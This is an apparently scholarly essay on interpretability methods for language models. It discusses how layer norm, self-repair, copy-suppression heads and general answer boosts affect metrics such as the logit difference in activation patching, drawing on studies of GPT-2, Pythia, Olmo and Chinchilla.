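Layer norm divides the residual stream by its standard deviation, so a component that makes the residual stream larger shrinks every logit. Suppose Mary's centred logit is 15 and John's is 12, and a component increases the standard deviation from 10 to 12.5 by writing in a direction that the unembedding matrix ignores. Ignoring fixed biases, the logits shrink to 80% of their size, so Mary's falls to 12, John's falls to 9.6, and the difference between them drops from 3 to 2.4. Direct logit attribution gives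 the component a score of zero for both names, while a table of centred logits makes it look like a suppressor of both. A control token helps here too, because pure rescaling would shrink its centred logit by the same 20%, for example from 5 to 4, and would leave a centred logit of 0 unchanged.

Stolfo and colleagues found that "entropy neurons" in the final MLP layer work this way. These neurons have large output weights but barely affect the logits directly. The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 small turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, and about a dozen directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on the result. The entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions.

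To test whether these neurons act through layer norm, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured the change in the model's prediction loss, then repeated the measurement with the layer norm scale held at its original value. Holding the scale fixed removed a substantial part of the effect for the six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found entropy neurons in several model families, and the largest model in which they found them was LLaMA2 7B, from 2023.

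Heimersheim and Nanda defend the logit difference partly by arguing that a component can easily add a fixed amount to it but cannot easily multiply it. Entropy neurons are an exception. For example, neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 small makes the model less confident when the model is repeating earlier text. When Stolfo and colleagues capped the neuron's activation at its earlier average, the entropy of the predictions (a measure of how spread out they are) fell by up to 70%. The neuron also became much less active when they disabled an induction head, which detects and continues repeated text. Patching an induction head may therefore change the logit difference partly by rescaling all the logits.

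*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) later removed the normalisation itself, building on *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024). It replaced the varying scale in GPT-2 models with a constant, one normalisation step at a time, and briefly retrained the model after each replacement. The resulting models predict text almost as well as the originals. In GPT-2 Medium, disabling the three strongest entropy neurons no longer affected the loss, which supports the idea that these neurons work through layer norm. The resulting models were also overconfident, though the loss of the neurons' effect may not be the only reason.

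Baroni and colleagues used these models to measure the error of direct logit attribution. They subtracted each attention head's output from the final residual stream, recomputed the normalisation, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the attributed value. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average effect in the original GPT-2 small (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%) and zero without layer norm.

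The 49% applies to single logits, and we expect a smaller error for a logit difference. If removing a head makes the residual stream 2% smaller, all the remaining logits grow by about 2%. That adds 0.3 to a logit of 15 but only 0.06 to a difference of 3. So the error probably affects the per-answer figures, which are the ones that can reveal inhibition, more than it affects their difference. A researcher who needs the per-answer figures can recompute the normalisation after removing each component, as Baroni and colleagues did, since this requires only the saved final residual stream. For GPT-2, the models without layer norm are an alternative, but their internals are only similar to those of the originals.

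### When later components react

Removing a component while the model runs is different from subtracting its contribution from the final sum, because later components can respond to its absence. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable one attention layer, another often compensates, and that late MLP layers tend to lower the model's most likely token. Heimersheim and Nanda cite that work for an estimate that the compensation replaces about 70% of the lost effect. If a head directly contributes 2 to the logit difference, disabling it may lower the difference by only 0.6. In the IOI circuit, Nanda notes that zeroing head 9.9, a Name Mover, significantly increases the direct contributions of a Negative Name Mover and a Backup Name Mover in later layers.

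The late MLPs could also explain the odd result in Qwen's last layer. If the MLP in that layer lowers "short" whenever "short" is the most likely answer, then replacing its output with one from a "long" prompt would remove the reduction and "short" would rise, which is what happened. The opposite patch, from a "short" prompt into a "long" one, should lower "short", and Rios-Sialer and colleagues found an effect of −0.264 on "short". They left the cause open and could not rule out an effect of the final normalisation.

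Applying direct logit attribution before and after an intervention can help trace such reactions. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* does this for a disabled head, adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs and attributing the rest of the compensation to the final layer norm. A researcher could do the same calculation separately for Mary and John to see, for example, whether a later head made up for a lost Name Mover by raising Mary's logit or by lowering John's.

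## Components that raise the score by lowering a wrong answer

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 small lower the logit of a token that the model is about to copy from earlier in the text. In the IOI task that token is the correct name, so the heads seem to work against the task. The same heads raise the score on some other prompts, where the token they lower is a wrong answer.

### How copy suppression works

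*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) aims to explain what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. One of its examples is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war".

1. Components in earlier layers predict "love", a word that already occurs in the text.
2. At the last token, head 10.7 responds to this prediction by attending back to the earlier "love".
3. The head's output lowers the logit of "love".

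"War" then gains probability, even if the head adds nothing to its logit.

To check the description, they first looked at the text where the head helps most. They replaced the head's effect on the output with its average and sampled from the 5% of completions where this did the most harm. In 80% of the sample, they saw all three steps: a token from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head acted, it was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and it was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

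The head's weights support the same account. For each token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would add to every logit if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. This result doesn't depend on the arbitrary zero point of the logits, because it uses only their ranking. They also calculated which token the head would attend to most when the model is predicting a given token, and in 95.7% of cases it was that same token.

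They then measured how much of the head's behaviour the description covers, by removing everything else. For each earlier token in the text, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit, and only if the token was among the 5% that the model was predicting most strongly. They replaced the rest with average values. To compare the resulting predictions with the intact model's, they used the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 if they are identical. They averaged it over OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text. If D(kept) is the divergence after this procedure and D(removed) is the divergence after replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average, then

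share explained = 1 − D(kept) / D(removed) = 76.9%.

In the 1% of cases where removing the head changes the predictions most, the share is 88.1%. This figure covers only the head's direct effect on the logits, though that accounts for most of the head's effect on the model's prediction loss. The procedure also keeps the head's own attention weights, so it doesn't explain how strongly the head will act in a given sentence, and McDougall and colleagues don't claim that it does.

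The evidence for copy suppression is weaker in other models. In GPT-2 Medium, the two heads that most clearly attend to predicted tokens are among the three most negative heads on the IOI task. Some Pythia models also contain a weaker form of copy suppression.

It is unclear why training produces such heads. Wang and colleagues guessed that they hedge the model's predictions, and head 10.7 does make GPT-2 small less overconfident. McDougall and colleagues also consider that earlier layers may copy too readily and the negative heads correct for it. They suggested studying models partway through training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) does this in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, using a task with a correct name and a repeated, wrong one. When the models do worst on the task, they are already writing the repeated name to the output, and the heads that suppress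 it develop later. This order fits the second explanation, but it would also fit others, and these heads may not work in the same way as head 10.7.

### One mechanism, two signs

On the IOI sentence, the Name Movers raise the logit of "Mary". Heads 10.7 and 11.10 respond by attending to "Mary" and lowering its logit, but not enough to change the model's top prediction. This lowers the logit difference, so the heads count as negative.

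Copy suppression also accounts for part of the compensation that follows when a researcher disables the Name Movers. The model then predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the two negative heads attend to "Mary" less and lower its logit less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation by later heads to these two. The Backup Name Movers instead attend to "Mary" more and raise its logit. Both responses increase the logit difference.

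Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found that the same two heads favour the true answer in another task. Each prompt states a falsehood and then repeats the sentence up to its last word, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small preferred the false answer to the true one on 96% of 10,000 such prompts. Ortu and colleagues calculated each head's direct contribution to the difference between the two answers' logits. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together supplied about 70% of the total contribution favouring the true answer.

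The heads attend mainly to "Google", although this number alone might lead one to look inside them for the knowledge that Apple developed the iPhone. The heads contribute −1.13 and −1.05 to the logit of the false answer, the lowest values of any heads in the model, and their contributions to the true answer are below the average for their layers. Ortu and colleagues conclude that the heads favour the fact by lowering the false answer's logit. Single values like −1.13 are meaningful only relative to some reference, but the token ranking that McDougall and colleagues computed from head 10.7's weights supports the conclusion.

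The heads also affect which answer the model gives. When Ortu and colleagues removed both, the share of true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. When they increased the heads' attention from the last token to the false answer fivefold, the share rose from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in the model Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%. But heads that recalled facts could also produce these results.

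The sign of the score follows from which token the heads lower.

| Prompt | Token that the heads lower | Correct answer | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All's fair in love and" | love | war | Up |
| The IOI sentence with Mary and John | Mary | Mary | Down |
| The iPhone prompt with "Google" | Google | Apple | Up |
| The iPhone prompt with "Apple" instead | Apple | Apple | Down |

The third row depends on which answer the researcher counts as correct. "Redefine" arguably prompts the model to answer "Google", and if "Google" were the correct answer, the two heads would be negative in this row too.

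On a task with two names, a head can also help by lowering the logit of the wrong one. In each of its three models, *Copying Before Suppression* identifies the head whose removal most weakens the preference for the correct name. These heads attend strongly to the second occurrence of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Their direct contributions to that name's logit are −6.22, −2.10 and −7.27, so they raise the logit difference.

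### Falsehoods or copies?

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the prediction in the last row of the table. It considered two explanations for the results of Ortu and colleagues: the heads might lower answers that the model treats as false, or they might lower any answer that the model is about to copy. Both explanations fit the prompts with false statements, so Campregher and colleagues replaced those statements with true ones. Strengthening the heads should then do little if they lower only falsehoods, but should make the true answer less likely if they lower copies in general.

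The share of true answers fell steadily as Campregher and colleagues multiplied the heads' attention by larger factors. In GPT-2 small it was below 90% at a factor of 5 and below 70% at a factor of 10. In Pythia-6.9B it was below 70% at a factor of 10, and the model mostly output "the" or "also" instead. They conclude that the heads suppress copying in general.

Large factors can also damage a model. On the prompts with false statements, GPT-2 small gave the true answer 5,274 times out of 10,000 at a factor of 10, but only 70 times at a factor of 100. When Campregher and colleagues strengthened random heads in the same layers as a control, the model mostly kept repeating the falsehood up to a factor of 10. This control used false statements, so it doesn't rule out damage in the test with true ones, but the decline in that test had already begun at factors of 5 or less.

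They also asked where the additional true answers came from. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject of the sentence contains the true answer. At a factor of 10, GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others, where it gave neither answer 45% of the time. So when the heads suppress the false answer, GPT-2 small may often be copying a different word from the prompt rather than recalling a fact. Pythia-6.9B depended less on such hints. On its prompts without hints, the share of true answers rose from about 30% to about 40%.

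Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that GPT-2 small gave the true answer to only 5,179 of the 10,000 original prompts when they removed the false statement. They built a new set of prompts whose facts the model could recall, and the main result still held. Strengthening the two heads by a factor of 5 raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%.

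They also replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" This change alone raised the share of true answers to about 50%. They then strengthened the heads again.

| GPT-2 small on 4,329 question prompts | True answer | False answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attention | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Attention of both heads times 5 | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

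Dotsinski and colleagues report 94% true answers, but this figure excludes prompts where the model gave neither answer. Across all prompts, the model gave the true answer 64% of the time. It gave the false answer on 1,996 fewer prompts, but the true answer on only 593 more. We would expect this from heads that lower one token without raising any particular alternative.

The effect also depends on the subject matter. When Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the original prompts into categories, strengthening the heads made true answers more common than false ones in only three: vehicles, computers and electronics, and internet and telecoms. Most vehicle and computer prompts are about who makes a product, and the product's name often begins with the maker's, as in "Honda Aviator".

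A prompt's subject matter can reverse the sign of a head's contribution. Campregher and colleagues found that head 24.5 in Pythia-6.9B shifts the logit difference toward the false answer when the answers are places and toward the true answer when they are languages. Its contribution averages only 0.03 over all prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so a researcher who looked only at the average would probably ignore it.

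It isn't clear how far this applies to newer models. In Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, Dotsinski and colleagues either strengthened the two heads that most favoured the true answer or switched off the one that most favoured the false answer. Both changes raised the share of true answers only slightly, from 15% to at most 22%. Suppression in this model may be spread over many heads, or direct logit attribution may fail to find the heads responsible.

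### Negation

A model could complete a prompt containing "not" with or without suppressing wrong answers. Given "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", it could raise the logits of animals in general and then lower those of amphibians, or it could construct a representation of "not an amphibian" that raises the logits of mammals and other suitable animals. Either way, the logit difference between "mammal" and "frog" would increase.

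Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, looked for both mechanisms in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They first located the attention layers that matter by letting the last token attend only to itself and the first token. When they did this around layer 14 of Llama, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply. They then calculated which tokens the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18 raised and lowered most, and had another language model judge the top ten of each.

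In more than 80% of the examples, at least one raised token fitted the negated phrase, such as "America" for "not in Asia". In more than 30%, at least one lowered token was related to the concept after "not", such as "Europeans" when that concept was Europe. Both kinds of evidence were most common at layer 14. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model uses both mechanisms but construction plays the larger role.

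These percentages count how often a relevant token appears on a list, not how far its logit moves. Many more words fit "not in Asia" than "Asia", so a relevant raised token may be easier to find by chance. Their study of later MLPs gives some further support. They split the MLP outputs into simpler features and examined about 20 prompts by hand. On eight prompts they found interpretable features, which promoted suitable answers, while the tokens these features lowered mostly made no sense.

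Zhou and colleagues also improved the score by removing components. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the correct answer on 95.2% of ordinary prompts but on only 50.5% of negated ones. They traced many of the errors to attention in later layers, which promotes answers associated with the concept even after "not". When they restricted attention at the last token from a certain layer onwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 67.8%, though this figure is somewhat inflated because they report the layer that worked best. If the removed attention had been promoting "frog", accuracy could have improved without any new support for "mammal", so a rise in score after removal is as ambiguous as one after patching.

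*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports the change in each answer's log-probability separately. The experiment used Gemma 3-12B-IT and 1,540 pairs of prompts in which negation changes the model's answer, for example from "Red" to "Blue". In the negated prompt, the experiment restored the part of head 31.13's output that comes from the answer tokens to its value without the negation. This raised the original answer's log-probability by 0.129 nats and lowered the alternative's by 0.028.

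This head seems mainly to suppress the original answer, but if the two answers share nearly all the probability, we can't tell from their log-probabilities which logit changed. Suppose the averages describe one such prompt, where the original answer starts at 17% and the alternative at 83%. They would then be consistent with either a rise of 0.157 in the original answer's logit or an equal fall in the alternative's.

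The head's output is better evidence. The change that negation causes in it lowers variants of "Red" and raises words related to black, not "Blue". So one head may suppress the original answer while other components promote the new one. Such experiments need a control. In a smaller model, Gemma 3-4B-IT, restoring five selected heads shifted the preference between the two answers by 29.5% on a normalised scale, but restoring random heads also shifted it by 12.0%.

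### Counting letters

It is just as easy to mistake a component that promotes a wrong answer for one that suppresses the right answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with correct answers from 1 to 3. Models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families did little better than guessing. But simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations at the end of the word recovered the correct count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers.

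To find where the models lose the correct count, Datta and colleagues converted the residual stream at each layer into probabilities, as if it were the final layer. They then subtracted the probability of the correct count from that of the model's eventual answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last MLP increased this gap by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention by 9 and the last MLP by 8. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the last MLP added about 7.5 points, nearly all of the late increase. Datta and colleagues describe these as negative components that suppress the correct answer.

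They acknowledge that the gap includes both a rise in the wrong answer and a fall in the right one. For example, suppose the answers 1, 2 and 3 start with equal logits and the correct count is 2.

| Change | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 0 points |
| Raise the logit of "1" by 1 | 58% | 21% | 36 points |
| Lower the logit of "2" by 1 | 42% | 16% | 27 points |

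The correct answer loses probability in both cases, but a component suppresses it only in the last row. Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" to nearly everything, so a simpler explanation may be that its late layers raise "1" whatever the word is. Datta and colleagues' description partly supports this, since they say the final layer increases the probability of Qwen's habitual answer by about 30%.

The choice of prompts also matters because the gap was calculated only for prompts that the model got wrong, where the final gap has to favour the wrong answer. It would be useful to include words in which the letter occurs once, since a component that always raises "1" would help on those words, while one that suppresses the correct count would do harm. Centred logits for the three counts would also show which of them each component changes.

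### When suppression belongs in the circuit

Strengthening heads 10.7 and 11.10 after a true statement made the model less likely to give the true answer. A researcher who ignored the difference between promotion and suppression could mistake them for heads that recall facts and expect strengthening them to be harmless or even helpful.

The two readings also lead to different predictions for a prompt that asks for the fact without stating anything first. Removing the heads should reduce the share of true answers if they recall facts, but if they suppress copies, it should matter only when the model is about to copy something else, such as a word in the product's name. The distinction matters less if the goal is only to make the model repeat fewer falsehoods in the original prompt format, because strengthening the heads achieves that under either reading.

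Suppression is still a cause of the model's answer. If a circuit is meant to explain why GPT-2 small sometimes ranks "Apple" above "Google", the two heads belong in it, because removing them makes that ranking much rarer. They don't belong in a circuit meant to explain how the model retrieves the fact that Apple developed the iPhone. We think the same principle applies to heads that lower the score. Wang and colleagues included the Negative Name Movers in the IOI circuit, and without them the circuit would favour "Mary" more strongly than the full model does.

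A component can lower a wrong answer without using the information that makes it wrong. One that lowers any name occurring twice does use that information on the IOI sentence, because the repetition rules out "John". Head 10.7, however, lowers "Google" on the iPhone prompt because the model is about to copy it, and it would lower "Apple" for the same reason. The head is therefore more accurately described as suppressing copies than as rejecting falsehoods, even in a circuit for the iPhone task.

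The heads in *Copying Before Suppression* attend to the repeated name, which could be a response to the repetition or to the model's prediction of that name. Testing them on a sentence that repeats a name the model doesn't predict next would help distinguish the two. A head that responds to repetition should still lower the name's logit, while a copy-suppression head should leave it mostly unchanged.

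## Components that raise all candidate answers together

The head that Zhang and Nanda imagined raises the logit of every name by the same amount. On a typical IOI sentence, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a probability of 49% and "John" about 1.4%. If such a head adds 1 to both logits, these probabilities rise to about 71% and 2%. The log-probability of "Mary" rises by 0.38 nats, but "Mary" is still 35 times as likely as "John", so the head hasn't helped the model choose between them.

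This head would score well on a metric based on Mary's probability or logit alone, which is partly why Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference. Their head is hypothetical, but several studies describe real components that behave much like it.

### Two jobs

To complete an IOI sentence, a model has to determine both that a name comes next and which name it is. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) point out in *Summing Up the Facts* that the circuit from Wang and colleagues covers only the choice of name. Wang and colleagues used the logit difference as their score, on sentences from templates that all call for a name. Chughtai and colleagues consider the choice of name a valid question to study, but want researchers to be explicit about what it leaves unexplained.

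Some models can find the right kind of answer without being able to pick the right one. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind, at 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters. The questions asked which of four options matched a given word, so they required no factual knowledge. Only the largest model did well. The two smaller ones had an average loss (−log p for the correct letter) of log 4, or about 1.39 nats, which is what a model gets if it gives each of the four letters 25%. They apparently put nearly all their probability on A, B, C and D, but didn't favour the correct letter.

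On a log-probability scale, raising all the candidate answers together can easily add more to the score than picking the correct one. Suppose the four answer letters in a multiple-choice question start with 0.1% of the probability between them, split equally. A component that raises all four equally until they have nearly all the probability adds 6.9 nats to the correct letter's log-probability, but accuracy stays at 25%. Picking the correct letter can then add at most another 1.39 nats.

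### Heads that raise every country

Chughtai and colleagues looked for both jobs in the recall of facts. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and mainly studied Pythia-2.8B. They used direct logit attribution to calculate how much each attention head added to the correct answer's logit, and how much of this came from the subject ("The Colosseum") and from the words of the relation ("is in the country of"). Averaging over the prompts for each relation, they called a head a relation head if the relation supplied more than ten times as much as the subject, a subject head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise.

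Relation heads raise many answers of the right kind, whatever the subject is. On a prompt that asks for the country of the Eiffel Tower, the most important relation head raised "territory" and "territories" most, with "England" fifth and "France" eleventh. On a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the equivalent head raised "soccer" more than "basketball". The MLPs at the last token also raise many sports or countries without favouring the correct one. Chughtai and colleagues compared the correct country with the five other countries that a head raised most, which slightly biases the comparison against the correct one. But the boosts also varied little from subject to subject, which supports their reading.

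These general boosts are large. Excluding several components that lower the correct answer, relation heads supplied 24% of its centred logit and MLPs 30%, so more than half came from components that mostly raise its competitors too. Subject heads supplied 18% and mixed heads 27%. Centring doesn't remove a boost to every country, because countries are only a small part of the vocabulary.

Chughtai and colleagues tested how much each group matters by removing its direct contribution to the logits and measuring the rise in the loss. The results vary by relation, as three examples show.

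| What the prompts ask for | Loss before removal | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sport a person plays | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| The country a landmark is in | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| The main nutrient in a food | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

On the country prompts, removing the relation heads raises the loss from 0.51 to about 4.1, which corresponds to the correct country's probability falling from 60% to less than 2%. Someone who saw only this result might search these heads for the knowledge that the Colosseum is in Italy.

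Removing a general boost can change the correct answer's log-probability far more than adding one. If countries together have 99% of the probability, raising all their logits equally adds at most 0.01 nats to the correct country's log-probability, but lowering them all by 8 subtracts 3.4 nats. A high starting probability for the candidates therefore protects well against unspecificity when a patch strengthens the boost, but very little when a patch weakens it.

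A larger model didn't fit the classification as well. In Pythia-6.9B, head 26.6 drew on the relation words alone, yet it raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that earlier heads had copied information about the player to the relation words. When they blocked attention from those words to the player's name, the head raised the same set of sports for every player. So to determine whether a head's boost is general, we have to compare its effects on several answers across several subjects, because knowing where it attends isn't enough.

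### Option letters

In multiple-choice questions the candidates are just four letters, which makes it easier to measure how much a component raises all of them and how much it favors the correct one. Lieberum and colleagues calculated each component's direct contribution to the correct letter in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, using 128 questions from MMLU. They considered measuring this contribution against either the mean over the whole vocabulary or the mean over A to D. Some hypothetical components show how the two measures differ.

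| What the component does | Average effect on the correct letter, against the vocabulary mean | Against the mean of A to D |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the correct letter by 2 | +2 | +1.5 |
| Raises all four letters by 2 | +2 | 0 |
| Lowers every other token by 2 | +2 | 0 |
| Always raises A by 2 | +0.5 | 0 |

(The last row assumes that each letter is correct equally often.) Lieberum and colleagues used the mean of A to D to study how the model picks the correct option, and they wrote that a full investigation would need both references. Their ranking left 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs), which accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. While exploring, they also found several components that identify the letters as possible answers regardless of which one is correct, but they did not study them further.

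Some of the 32 heads are called "uniform" because they spread their attention roughly evenly over the four letters, not because they boost all four equally. An equal boost does not affect this ranking, so the heads on the list must also favour the correct letter on average. Most of the 13 MLPs strongly helped one or two letters when those letters were correct, and did little for the others or even harmed them. A component that always raises A would produce a similar pattern, so breaking such an average down by letter is useful.

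In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe and colleagues examined what raises all the answer letters. For one of their models, the open 32-layer Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, they converted the outputs of layers and components into logits on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a short text. At layer 29, both the MLP and the attention output strongly raised the letters' logits. The MLP raised all four by nearly the same amount, so the gap between the predicted letter and the next one stayed close to zero. The attention outputs of layers 26, 27 and 29 widened this gap.

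Their results also show why they used both logits and probabilities. Layer 31 raised the logits of all tokens without changing the probabilities, so a plot of the letters' logits alone would make the layer seem to support the letters. A plot of probabilities alone can hide a real effect, because a letter that starts near 0% cannot visibly fall even if a component greatly lowers its logit. If all four letters rise together against the rest of the vocabulary, both plots go up, and only the differences between the letters show that the model is no closer to choosing one.

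When the prompt included three solved examples, the last layers of Olmo raised all the answer letters more than they did without examples, and the predicted letter ended up with nearly all the probability. It had less of the probability without examples, although accuracy was similar. Researchers who scored these prompts by the probability of the correct letter would find a large improvement and might conclude that the model had become better at choosing the answer.

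However, heads don't divide neatly into those that raise every letter and those that favour one. In each layer of Olmo, only one to four of the 32 heads had a noticeable effect on any letter, and the heads that raised the letters most in total generally also favoured one letter over another. For example, a head might add 2 to A and 1.5 to each of B, C and D. Reporting a shared boost of 1.5 and an extra 0.5 for A is clearer than calling this head either general or specific.

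It can also be unclear whether a component raises the letters that label the options or always raises A, B, C and D. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's middle layers still gave some probability to A, B, C and D, and the model switched to the correct set only at layer 29. A component that raises A to D in every multiple-choice question would look helpful when those letters label the options, but it would raise the wrong letters on these prompts.

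### Questions with several right answers

A task can also require a boost to every candidate. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They kept only the prompts for which all three answers were correct, leaving 116 to 1,285 prompts for each combination of model and topic. At each of the three answer steps, they converted the attention and MLP outputs into logits for the subject and all three answers.

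From the middle layers onwards, the MLPs raised the logits of all three answers at every step, including answers the model had already given. From about layer 28, attention lowered the logits of the earlier answers, and so did the MLPs. For example, if a model has just answered "Beijing" to a question about China, its MLPs still raise "Beijing" along with "Shanghai" and "Guangzhou", and later layers then lower "Beijing". This lowering resembles copy suppression. Yan and Jia isolated what attention takes from an earlier answer and found that it lowers that answer's logit in the final layers.

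At the second step, the logit difference between "Shanghai" and "Beijing" would reflect the late suppression but little of the MLPs' contribution. The log-probability of "Shanghai" would reflect both. The MLPs boost Chinese cities in general, but raising these three cities rather than Paris or Lima requires knowledge about China, so it would be odd to call their contribution unspecific. Whether a component is unspecific therefore depends on which answers count as candidates.

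The evidence that the MLPs raise these answers in particular is incomplete. Yan and Jia treated any positive logit as promotion, but raw logits have no meaningful zero. Yan and Jia also did not track an unrelated city or an ordinary word for comparison. All three answers would also have positive logits if the MLPs boosted all cities, or the whole vocabulary, as happens in Olmo's layer 31.

Another experiment partly answers this objection. Yan and Jia prevented the last token from attending to the subject and measured how the MLP outputs changed. With access to the subject, the MLPs gave higher logits to the answers and, in later layers, lower logits to the subject itself, so the effect was not the same for all tokens. Tracking "Paris" on the prompts about China would show whether the effect was the same for all cities.

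They also asked whether separate attention heads promote and suppress tokens. They counted a head as promoting a token if the logit it gave that token was more than one standard deviation above the average for the heads in its layer, and as suppressing the token if the logit was more than one standard deviation below. Heads that often promoted one of the four tokens also often suppressed one, which suggests that the two functions may not be independent. This evidence is fairly weak, since a head with large outputs would pass both thresholds more often regardless of its function.

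### Prompts that cancel the boost

A researcher can avoid many general boosts before choosing a metric by using prompts that all call for the same kind of answer, because patching measures only the effect of what differs between the two runs. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of every name whenever a sentence calls for a name. In the usual IOI experiment, both prompts call for a name, so the head adds 2 in both runs and swapping its output changes nothing, not even Mary's probability. But if the corrupted prompt were "John and Mary went to the store. The weather was very", the patch would add 2 to the logit of every name, and Mary's probability would rise.

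Chughtai and colleagues took pairs of prompts with the same relation but different subjects, such as two athletes, and patched the outputs of the five most important relation heads from one prompt into the other. On the sport prompts, neither the log-probability nor the logit difference changed on average. Yet removing the relation heads' direct contribution from such prompts had raised the loss by 254%. The results are compatible because the heads help the model name a sport but have little effect on which sport it names.

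The same design makes one of the Chinchilla results easier to interpret. Lieberum and colleagues patched all 45 components at once from one MMLU question into another with a different correct letter, and recovered most of the performance. They measured this partly by the loss over the full vocabulary, which could improve if the patch raised all four letters together. But both prompts were multiple-choice questions, so any component that raises all four letters was probably about as active before the patch as after it.

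The choice of prompts can also determine which function a patch detects. When Wiegreffe and colleagues patched Olmo between versions of a question that differed only in the position of the correct option, layer 24 was decisive. When they kept the position fixed and changed the labels from A–D to 1–4, layer 29 was the key layer. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the answer's position and layer 29 the symbol at that position.

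This protection can also hide heads that matter. Zhang and Nanda note that if an intervention doesn't affect a head, the head won't show up on any metric. Its absence from the results therefore doesn't show that the model could do without it, as the relation heads illustrate.

The boost can also differ in strength between matched prompts. On the country prompts, Chughtai and colleagues found that patching relation heads tended to help when the correct answer had a low probability, and they suggest that the patch alters some "confidence" feature of the model. This could simply be regression to the mean. If a general boost is unusually weak on one prompt, replacing it with the boost from another prompt will usually strengthen it. The correct answer then gains probability, although the patch carries no information about which country is correct.

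Patching a different component can have the same effect indirectly. Suppose an early head's output differs between the two prompts, and this difference makes a later head raise all names more strongly. Patching the early head then raises Mary's probability, so the early head gets a high score even though it only makes names in general more likely. The logit difference avoids this error if the later head raises both names' logits equally.

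However, the relation heads raise the logits of some countries more than others, and this pattern is consistent across subjects. Suppose a patch strengthens a head so that it adds 1.5 to the logit for "Italy" and 1.1 to the logit for "Spain". The logit difference between the right and wrong country improves by 0.4 on a prompt about the Colosseum and worsens by 0.4 on a prompt about the Alhambra, where "Spain" is correct. The head has no information about either building, but it would appear to help in an experiment that used only Italian landmarks. With equal numbers of Italian and Spanish landmarks, the average change would be zero.

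### When the boost is what matters

Some questions require measuring the general boost itself, such as why GPT-2 small predicts a name after "gave a bottle of milk to", why a model answers a multiple-choice question with something other than a letter, or what solved examples add to a prompt. The logit difference would miss most of the answer to each of these questions. It would also reveal very little in the two smaller Chinchilla models, although they must contain some mechanism for answering with a letter.

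These questions need prompts that differ in the kind of answer they call for and share as much of the rest as possible.

| Pair of prompts | What differs | What a patch can mainly detect |
|---|---|---|
| "The Colosseum is in the country of" and "Machu Picchu is in the country of" | The subject | Components that pick the country |
| "The Colosseum is in the country of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" | The relation | Components that find the kind of answer |

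For the IOI task, the second prompt could be "John and Mary went to the store. John bought a bottle of". It contains the same two names as the original and repeats the same one, but the next word should be a drink rather than a name. Patching a general name-boosting head between the two prompts should have a clear effect.

The researcher can then score the total probability of the candidates and compare each candidate's logit with those of a few control words to check that the candidates rose together.

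The direction of the patch also matters. Noising is the better test when the model is already nearly certain that a country comes next, because patching a head's output from the "city of" prompt into the "country of" prompt may lower the total considerably, while strengthening the head would hardly change it.

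## How the choice of metric changes what is found

Two researchers who patch the same model but use different metrics can get different lists of important heads. We can predict how the lists will differ by asking whether each metric cancels a boost that all the candidates share, whether it adds promotion and suppression together, whether it saturates, and whether it can show that a component does harm.

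### Checking the standard table

Heimersheim and Nanda rate five metrics in a table of desirable and undesirable properties. Most of their ratings agree with the algebra of softmax, but a few need correcting.

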